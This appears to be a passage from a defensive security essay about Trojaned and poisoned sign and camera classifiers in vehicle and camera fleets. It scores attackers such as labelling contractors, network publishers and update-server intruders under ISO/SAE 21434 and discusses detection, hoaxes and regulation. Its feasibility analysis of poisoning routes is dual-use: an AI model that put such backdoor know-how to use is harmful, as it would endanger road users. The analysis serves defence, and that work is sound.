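An operator that owns its cars can move faster. Fox Business reports that after Waymo's flood incident on 20 April 2026, all the affected vehicles had an interim update by the end of the day. The update did not end the problem. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported a pause in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water.

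Waymo's trouble with school buses is a clearer case of an update that reached the cars but didn't fix the fault. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says that the company sent out an update in November 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing stopped buses, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, then counted at least five more violations. US regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations regulators knew of by then had happened after the update.

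Everyone involved in that case knew what a school bus looked like and could test for it. A carmaker removing a Trojan from a model without knowing the trigger could not run such a test. It would have to retrain from a source it trusted, check which labels the old model had influenced, and accept some doubt about whether the repair had worked.

Other software can also delay a repair. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that stored a model's outputs and needed the old version to keep running beside the new one until enough new outputs had accumulated, which slowed urgent security fixes. They had more success leaving the classifier unchanged and putting separate defence programs in front of it, which engineers could replace quickly. While the carmaker retrains the sign model, it could send out a small program that detects a known trigger sticker.

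A carmaker whose fleet runs more than one model version can look for Trojans by comparing how the versions read the same sign. If cars with the old model read a sign as "stop" and cars with the new one read it as a speed limit, the carmaker knows which location and release to investigate. The comparison works only if the old version doesn't contain the same Trojan.

### Stopping a healthy fleet

An operator that believes its model contains a Trojan may stop its own fleet, so an attacker may not need to make any car misread a sign.

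Real outages give an idea of the consequences. On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quotes a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that more than 1,000 operate in the city, so the fault stopped roughly a tenth of them.

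Police reported no injuries and gave the cause as a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed their rule for minimising risk, which was to stop where they were. Other vehicles then rear-ended some of them. A hundred days later, service in Wuhan was still suspended. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) describes a suspension of robotaxi authorisation in China that lasted several months. If the commentary is right about the cause, a rule that makes sense for one car with a broken connection was a hazard when a hundred cars followed it at once.

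Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A burst of requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

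Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 50 people can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 90 requests a minute, but at 150 the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about ten minutes. An attacker might produce the same queue by lowering the classifiers' confidence in many cars, without causing any wrong labels. Nobody reports such an attack, but a success rate for wrong labels would not measure it.

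A hoax could take even less effort. Someone could film a car misreading a stickered sign and claim to have planted a Trojan throughout the fleet. The sticker might be an evasion attack on a clean model, or the video might be fake. The carmaker could investigate, but a scan can't prove that a model has no Trojan. Suppose stopping the fleet would cost $5 million and an active Trojan would cost $500 million if the fleet kept driving. On expected cost alone, the carmaker should stop the fleet once it thinks the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true, and a competent video might well persuade it of that.

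A less disruptive response would make the hoax less rewarding. The carmaker could turn off sign recognition and rely on maps, lower the cars' top speed, or return some cars to an earlier model. When Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, it kept its cars running on ordinary streets. But partial restrictions can also expand. The Straits Times reports that California later barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and that the company then halted freeway driving across the country.

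Biologists call the general problem autoimmunity, in which the body's defences attack its own cells. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, compare it with security software that blocks legitimate programs, and point out that reducing false alarms often means missing more real attacks. This is an argument by analogy, but a fleet operator does face that trade-off, and an attacker can exploit the false alarms.

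### What a fleet can notice

A fleet operator can release a new model to some of its cars first and watch them, which someone with only one device can't do. If 1,000 cars run the new model for seven days, a fault that occurs once per 1,000 car-days should show up about seven times, and the chance of seeing it at least once is above 99.9%.

A Trojan whose trigger a car meets by accident once per 10 million car-days is another matter. The chance that any of the 1,000 cars meets it in the week is

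7,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.07%

The carmaker would need about 30 million car-days of driving for a 95% chance that a car encounters the trigger. That would take 82 years with 1,000 cars, or 300 days with the whole fleet, but by then every car would have the Trojan. Even if a car encountered the trigger, somebody would still have to notice the error. If the trigger never occurs by accident, the attacker can wait until the release is complete before placing it on the road.

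Staged release is still worth doing because it catches incompatible software and poisoning that causes frequent errors. It also limits how many cars install a bad model before some other warning arrives. An attacker who controls the update servers could try to skip the stages, so something those servers don't control has to enforce the limit.

The fleet has a better chance of catching a Trojan once the attacker uses it. In the example of the stickered stop sign, 200 cars pass each day and the attack succeeds on 60% of them. If the cars report when a sign contradicts the map, five reports would arrive in about an hour on average. The carmaker could then warn the cars that had not yet reached the junction, and the attack might affect five or ten cars instead of 120. The cars would have to send these reports immediately, and the software would have to act on them without waiting for a new model.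 The warnings would not protect the first few cars, or a single person the attacker had targeted. They would rarely help the camera company, since an intruder may pass only one camera.

In *Principles of Security*, a report written for the US Navy in 2008, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013) argued for defences of this sort. They compared the internet with a town in which every household must defend itself because no police patrol the streets. They wrote that computers had no way to share what one of them had detected, or to block an attack before it reached its target. The carmaker can do both within its own fleet, since it can collect reports and send instructions, but it has no comparable system with the camera company. Evtimov and colleagues suggest a public database of model failures, like the existing one for software flaws. The camera company could then at least read that the carmaker had found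 a Trojan in the neural network they share.

Stacey and Bar-Yam's remedy included security software that spreads itself from machine to machine. This would be a poor choice for a fleet, because anyone who gained control of the software would have a second channel for sending updates to the fleet.

### Different models for different cars

Using several models is the obvious remedy for the problem of a shared one, and the literature on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, offers some support. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without an unexpected shock and even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. However, its model concerns employers screening applicants, and cars do not compete with one another when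 they read a stop sign. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result on matching markets that is closer to the fleet's problem, in which a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches but make outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against concluding that monoculture is bad from a quick comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. The paper argues against objections based on fairness and people's control over decisions, so it doesn't settle the question for security. But its warning still applies, and calculating the risk is a better guide than the comparison with farming.

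Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of getting a Trojan into any one model, and the carmaker splits its cars evenly between two models with separate suppliers.

| | Any cars affected | All cars affected | Expected share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two models, separate suppliers | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two models, mostly shared suppliers | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1% |

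Using two separate models makes a fleet-wide Trojan a hundred times less likely. It also nearly doubles the chance of a Trojan somewhere in the fleet, because the attacker has two sets of suppliers to try. The average share of cars affected stays the same. If 0.8 percentage points of the risk come from a pretrained network that both firms downloaded, as the last row assumes, most of the benefit of buying sign models from two firms disappears.

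Whether the tradeoff of using two models instead of one is worthwhile depends on the harm. If 100,000 Trojaned cars are much more than twice as bad as 50,000, for example because hospitals or tow trucks could not cope, then two models are better. Against a burglar targeting five particular houses, a camera fleet with two models is hardly safer than a fleet with one.

A second model also raises the cost of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once per 10,000 car-days, the carmaker needs about 30,000 car-days without seeing it, and a second model needs another 30,000. If the testing budget is fixed, each model gets half as much testing, and the carmaker may ship more ordinary faults to avoid a rare malicious one.

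Schrom and colleagues give the best practical case for diversity. They note that attacks on common systems often miss the users of uncommon ones, and that most programs and operating systems now place data at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes an attack prepared on one machine harder to reuse on another. They think varied programming could protect connected devices as a population, but they concede that costs push companies towards standard designs, and that common design and poor security may leave the devices open to a large attack anyway. Moving data around in memory doesn't change a program's answers, so its maker needn't test every arrangement. Classifiers lack this advantage, because two networks with different weights will sometimes classify the same sign differently.

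*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, 2019) went further and had devices generate several new models of their own after deployment. In tests on three datasets, including one of road signs, evasion attacks designed on the factory model transferred poorly to the new models. Consulting the models one after another cut computing time by a factor of up to five. This evidence concerns evasion, however, and if a device derived its new models from a Trojaned original, they might all inherit the Trojan. The carmaker could also no longer check the new models' weights against a signed file.

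The carmaker could run two models in every car and compare their answers instead of dividing the fleet. Evtimov and colleagues recommend models that check each other as a way to make attacks harder. If the models came from separate suppliers, the attacker would have to corrupt both to make them agree on a wrong answer, and the chance of corrupting both is 0.01% in the example above. Corrupting either one would still cause disagreements and perhaps make cars slow down, so some of the risk would shift from wrong answers to lost service.

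Two sign models will sometimes disagree even when neither is poisoned. If they differ on one sign in 1,000 and each car passes 200 signs a day, a fleet of 100,000 cars would have 20,000 disagreements a day to resolve. A second model that reads only stop and give-way signs would produce far fewer, need less testing and fit more easily on the car's chip. If the carmaker built this second model from a different pretrained network and used different labellers, it would probably get more protection for its money than from two complete sign models.

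## Judging which attacks are plausible

A carmaker cannot defend equally well against a dishonest labeller, a hacked update server and an outsider using a billboard, so it has to decide where to spend its money. Many vehicle companies base these decisions on ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles.

### Points for difficulty

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps of an assessment under the standard. Engineers name an asset, such as the correct output of the sign model, and describe the damage that compromising it would cause. They rate this impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then trace each path an attacker could take and rate how feasible it is.

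The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
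| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Elapsed time includes both finding and exploiting the weakness. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the window of opportunity depends on whether the attacker needs physical or logical access and for how long.

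More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An expert (6) who needs three weeks (4), public information (0), easy access (1) and an ordinary computer (0) scores 11, so the attack is highly feasible. Engineers then look up the risk, from 1 to 5, in a matrix like this example from the standard:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
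|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If several paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one can determine its rating.

Another of the standard's methods rates feasibility only by how the attacker connects. It always rates network attacks as highly feasible and physical attacks as having very low feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, object that a fleet-wide key behind an open debug port then gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested secure chip. They show that the third method, which uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws, has the same defect. The connection-based method can also overrate poisoning attacks. An attack by a labelling contractor who works over the internet would be rated highly feasible, however hard it was to plant a Trojan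 with labels alone.

The attack-potential method avoids this but is very sensitive to its inputs. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, the same attack on the same chip receives four different ratings. The attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to get past a check on startup or update files. The attack scores 27 points for the first person to work it out, practising on their own unit. It scores 11 for someone who repeats it later on their own unit, 15 for a workshop employee, and 21 for a stranger who must secretly remove and refit the part.

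Breier and Hou also cite industry criticism that the method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, partly because analysts disagree about what a window of opportunity is. In earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. A total still helps show which assumption decides a rating.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

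Countries that apply UN Regulation 155 require a cybersecurity risk assessment before approving a vehicle type. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation's requirements as closely matching those of ISO/SAE 21434.

The current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system, certified for at most three years at a time. The system must cover vehicles during development, production and their years on the road, and the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current and continually monitor for attacks. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the risks from every threat listed in part A of Annex 5.

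Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in that annex, in seven groups that include servers and communication channels. Upstream, a vehicle-security company, also counts 23 mitigations. Breier and Hou mention entries on stolen cryptographic keys, forgotten debug ports and tampered electronics. None of these accounts mentions training data or trained models. But they are short, and a general entry on altered software might cover a changed weight file.

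The carmaker can't leave out poisoning just because it isn't on the list, since the regulation also requires it to consider "other relevant threats". But an assessor working through the list may have little reason to ask who labelled the training images. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", a definition that fits a hacked control unit better than a false label.

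The regulation's supplier requirements apply to the carmaker but not to the camera company. The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on "contracted suppliers" and service providers, which should include a labelling firm. Someone who put a pretrained network online for anyone to download has no contract with the carmaker. But the regulation separately requires carmakers to identify supplier-related risks through the supply chain, so an authority could reasonably ask about the network anyway.

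### Six attackers against the carmaker

The scores below are judgements. Each attacker wants cars in ordinary traffic to report a sign the attacker chooses, and the impact is severe because people could die. Time counts the attacker's own work but not the wait for the carmaker's next release. Rented computers count as standard equipment. The scores assume that the carmaker keeps its two update repositories separate, as Uptane recommends, and that the attacker with physical access is a mechanic who has one car for a day or two.

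| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | 4: weeks of trial training | 6: choosing labels that pass checks | 3: images and instructions come with the job | 1: routine access to labels | 0: rented computers | 14, medium |
| Mechanic with one car | 4: a known hardware attack, plus work on the model | 6: changing a model's weights | 0: can study a similar car | 4: has the car for a day or two | 4: tools that cause hardware faults | 18, medium |
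| Publisher of the pretrained network | 17: making the Trojan survive retraining | 6: designing such a Trojan | 3: retraining settings are not public | 0: can alter the file at any time | 0: rented computers | 26, very low |
| Intruder in the update servers | 17: two separate systems to enter | 8: skills in networks, cars and models | 3: internal release procedures | 4: access ends when staff notice | 0: ordinary computer | 32, very low |
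| Roadside outsider | 17: months of altered scenes | 6: an attack that works with correct labels | 7: upload and filtering rules are secret | 4: open road, but the cars choose what to upload | 4: controllable screens | 38, very low |
| Person controlling 100 hacked cars | 17: breaking into the cars first | 8: skills in cars and models | 7: checks on reports are secret | 4: access ends with a security update | 4: tools for studying the first car | 40, very low |

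With severe impact, the contractor and the mechanic have a risk of 4, and everyone else has a risk of 2.

The time scale strongly affects these results. If the publisher needed less than a month instead of up to six, their total would fall from 26 to 13 and their rating would rise from very low to high. With the same change, the intruder would move to medium, with 19 points. The outsider and the person with the hacked cars would stay at very low, with 25 and 27 points, so their low rankings are more secure. The contractor, who ranks at the top, would drop from medium to very low if the wait for the next release counted as part of the attack and pushed the total time past a month.

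The five factors also don't measure motive or the chance of getting caught. A labelling firm that poisoned one customer's data could lose all its customers if caught. It would also have to falsify enough labels to affect the classifier while passing checks on each class. The small poisoning budgets in published experiments do not guarantee that this would work on a fleet's data.

The mechanic's high place has a different weakness. Breier and Hou say that one path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. In their notation, path P′ dominates P if

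C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every component

where C is the set of damage scenarios a path can cause and v is its list of factor levels. A dominated path adds nothing to the risk as long as the easier one exists. A mechanic who wants one car to crash could damage its brakes, which takes less time, less expertise and no special equipment. The Trojan matters only if the mechanic wants something that brake damage cannot provide, such as a fault that appears at one particular place months later.

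An outsider at the roadside who cares about only one junction has little reason to spend months poisoning a model if a sticker can fool an unpoisoned one.

### Cheap cameras and whole fleets

ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles, but the same points can be applied to the camera fleet for comparison. The scores below assume that the camera company protects its updates with one secret key stored in every camera and uses its own labelling contractor. The impact of a missed burglar is major rather than severe.

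| Attacker | Points, cars | Points, cameras | Devices that could carry the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | 14 | 14 | One whole fleet |
| Person with physical access | 18 | 11 | One device, unless it holds a shared key |
| Publisher of the pretrained network | 26 | 26 | Both fleets |
| Intruder in the update servers | 32 | 11 | One whole fleet |
| Roadside outsider | 38 | 40 | One whole fleet |
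| Person controlling devices | 40 | 18 | One whole fleet |

The update-server intruder moves from fourth place to joint first. An attacker who has studied a shop-bought camera needs weeks instead of months (4), one kind of expert skill (6), no secret information (0), easy network access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). Forged messages might make the break-in unnecessary. Proper public-key signatures and well-separated servers would raise the total back towards the carmaker's 32.

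An installer who handles a customer's camera needs about a week (1) and ordinary tools (0), if the debug port is open. The other three scores are the same as the mechanic's, for a total of 11. An attacker who wants to send false reports can buy cameras instead of hacking cars. This takes weeks (4) and expertise in models (6). Access is easy (1), but the company's checks on reports are still secret (7), for a total of 18. Poisoning through the scene becomes slightly harder. The outsider doesn't need screens but has to appear in front of many private cameras, so the window of opportunity is difficult (10).

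Compression is another obstacle for the publisher's Trojan in the camera model, but it does not change the score because the scale already allows up to six months for the work.

The order changes again if the carmaker sets aside attacks that affect only one car. The mechanic falls from second place to last, and the publisher, who could affect both fleets, rises to second.

An attack that requires physical access can also affect many cameras if the attacker can get their shared key from one of them. Breier and Hou call this extended leverage. They propose that when the impact would be major or severe, engineers should rely on a device's resistance to such an attack only after seeing test results.

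This rule was developed for hardware attacks, but it would also be useful for the publisher's Trojan. The 17 points for time are based on the assumption that retraining makes the attack difficult. If the carmaker has never tested this, it should use the lower figure of 4, which gives the publisher 13 points and a risk of 5. The carmaker could test the assumption by planting a harmless Trojan in a copy of the network and retraining the copy as usual. This would take little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, although removing one Trojan wouldn't prove that retraining removes them all.

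### What practitioners worry about

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, report interviews by Microsoft staff with 28 organisations. The interviewers asked which attack on machine learning would do the most harm to each organisation. Poisoning came first with 10 answers, ahead of model theft with 6. Four chose a model with a backdoor, and none chose an altered physical object or an attack on the supply chain. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

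The organisations that feared poisoning had not necessarily experienced it. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that publicity around Microsoft's chatbot Tay may explain the fear. One security analyst put ordinary attacks first: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure against manipulation, which would help a dishonest supplier.

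These interviews took place six years ago and are now mainly of historical interest. The organisations did not make cars or drones, which may be why nobody chose altered objects.

A later study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), used a questionnaire that described particular attacks. Practitioners said whether each attack was relevant to their work and explained why. The coding of their answers distinguishes those who had encountered a threat from those who had not, which a ranking of fears can't do.

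*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares academic threat models with how companies use AI. Earlier studies had found low to medium concern among practitioners. The paper suggests that the concern may be low because companies grant little access to their models, which keeps the attack surface small.

This is less reassuring for a fleet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The carmaker sells a copy of its model with every car, and it collects training images on roads that anyone can use. Access to the training process may still be rare, which would fit the low feasibility of most poisoning attacks in the table. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly describes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk, and attacks on a running model as highly relevant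 to autonomous vehicles.

### The record of real attacks

A record of confirmed attacks would be better evidence than opinions, but the available counts combine attacks from different kinds of sources. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) studied what they call 89 real-world attack scenarios, though the sources they list add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI), 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research literature. They found that convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use, were among the most frequent targets. Because the collection includes attacks from the literature, it can't show how often criminals attack such networks.

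The 2023 study of web poisoning by Carlini and colleagues, the March 2025 NIST taxonomy, and the 2025 study of vehicle supply chains by Haque and colleagues do not describe a poisoned or Trojaned vision model in a deployed vehicle or camera, although such a case would have been relevant to all three. None of them is a systematic search of incident databases, so the lack of a confirmed case in them is weak evidence that none occurred up to 2025 and no evidence about 2026.

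One explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4 through an attack on the car's internal network. Making a car misread a sign would not help someone steal it. The criminals behind the DoFun malware used an update channel they controlled to commit advertising fraud and sell access to internet connections.

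Researchers also tend to find simple routes of attack. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debug, programming, startup, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. The ten studies are not a random sample, but they suggest that engineers should look for open ports before worrying about elaborate laboratory attacks.

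The other explanation is that attacks go unrecognised. When a Trojan makes a car misread a sign, the result looks much like an ordinary error. The carmaker may add the image to the training set, release a new model and never investigate the old weights. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to log data that can help analyse an attack, but investigators can't tell from a car's log who changed a training label a year earlier.

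How much the lack of confirmed cases proves depends on the chance q that somebody recognises and reports an attack. If there have been N attacks and the chance is the same for each, the probability of no confirmed case is

(1 − q)^N

If each attack has a 10% chance of being confirmed, twenty attacks would all remain unknown about 12% of the time, while a hundred would almost certainly have produced at least one confirmed case. If the chance is only 1%, a hundred attacks would all remain unknown about 37% of the time. Nobody knows the chance for Trojan attacks, but it is probably higher for attacks that injure people than for attacks that stop a camera from reporting a burglar.

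The first explanation has more direct support, because the thefts and fraud show what some attackers do. But those attackers wanted money. A government or a saboteur might value a fault that looks accidental, and would also be the least likely to appear in a public database.

### Common faults in threat models

Many Trojan experiments give the attacker full control of training without identifying who would have it. BadNets names an outside firm, but a carmaker that trains its own model has no such firm. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman et al., 2021) distinguishes eleven kinds of access, from every component of the training system to only the scene that a sensor records. A useful threat model specifies which people have each kind of access, such as a contractor who writes labels but can't edit images.

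Small differences in access matter even among poisoning attacks. *FRAME* (2025), a risk framework, separates attacks by whether the attacker has the real training data or only similar data, and by whether they get feedback during training or only once the model is in service. An experiment that gives the attacker the real data and constant feedback may greatly overstate what a contractor with neither could do.

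Researchers can also make an attack look easier than it is by testing it on a simplified training process. Bitton and colleagues contrast a typical research setup, with a fixed dataset on one computer, with a company's production system, which validates new data, compares new models with old ones on live inputs, monitors performance and retrains often. These steps may stop a Trojan that works in the research setup. The production system also has more components that an attacker can corrupt, so testing only the research setup can miss entry points.

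Conventional security tools have the reverse problem: they take too little account of models. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) found that none of the popular threat-modelling tools it considered focused on AI systems. Bitton and colleagues note that standard risk tools treat a file of training data like any other file. An analyst may then conclude that an attacker who changes the file has compromised only one storage server, when the change could affect every car that installs the next model trained on it.

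Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that threat models in much of the research consider only the classifier's output. Another shortcut is to assume that one person can carry out every step of an attack. A supplier who can plant a Trojan may have nobody to put the trigger sticker on a road in another country, and a local criminal who has the sticker may have no way to plant the Trojan. If the attack needs both of them, the threat model should include how they would find and trust each other.

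Ratings also go out of date. An attack that took its inventors six months may take a week once they have published the method, and cars can stay on the road for well over a decade. A carmaker that relies on keeping its model design secret may lose that protection too, because anyone who buys a car can try to extract the model. Breier and Hou recommend treating such knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker couldn't recover it from a purchased unit. They also recommend reopening an assessment whenever someone publishes an attack on a component the vehicle uses. For a classifier, a new method for making Trojans survive retraining should prompt the same review.
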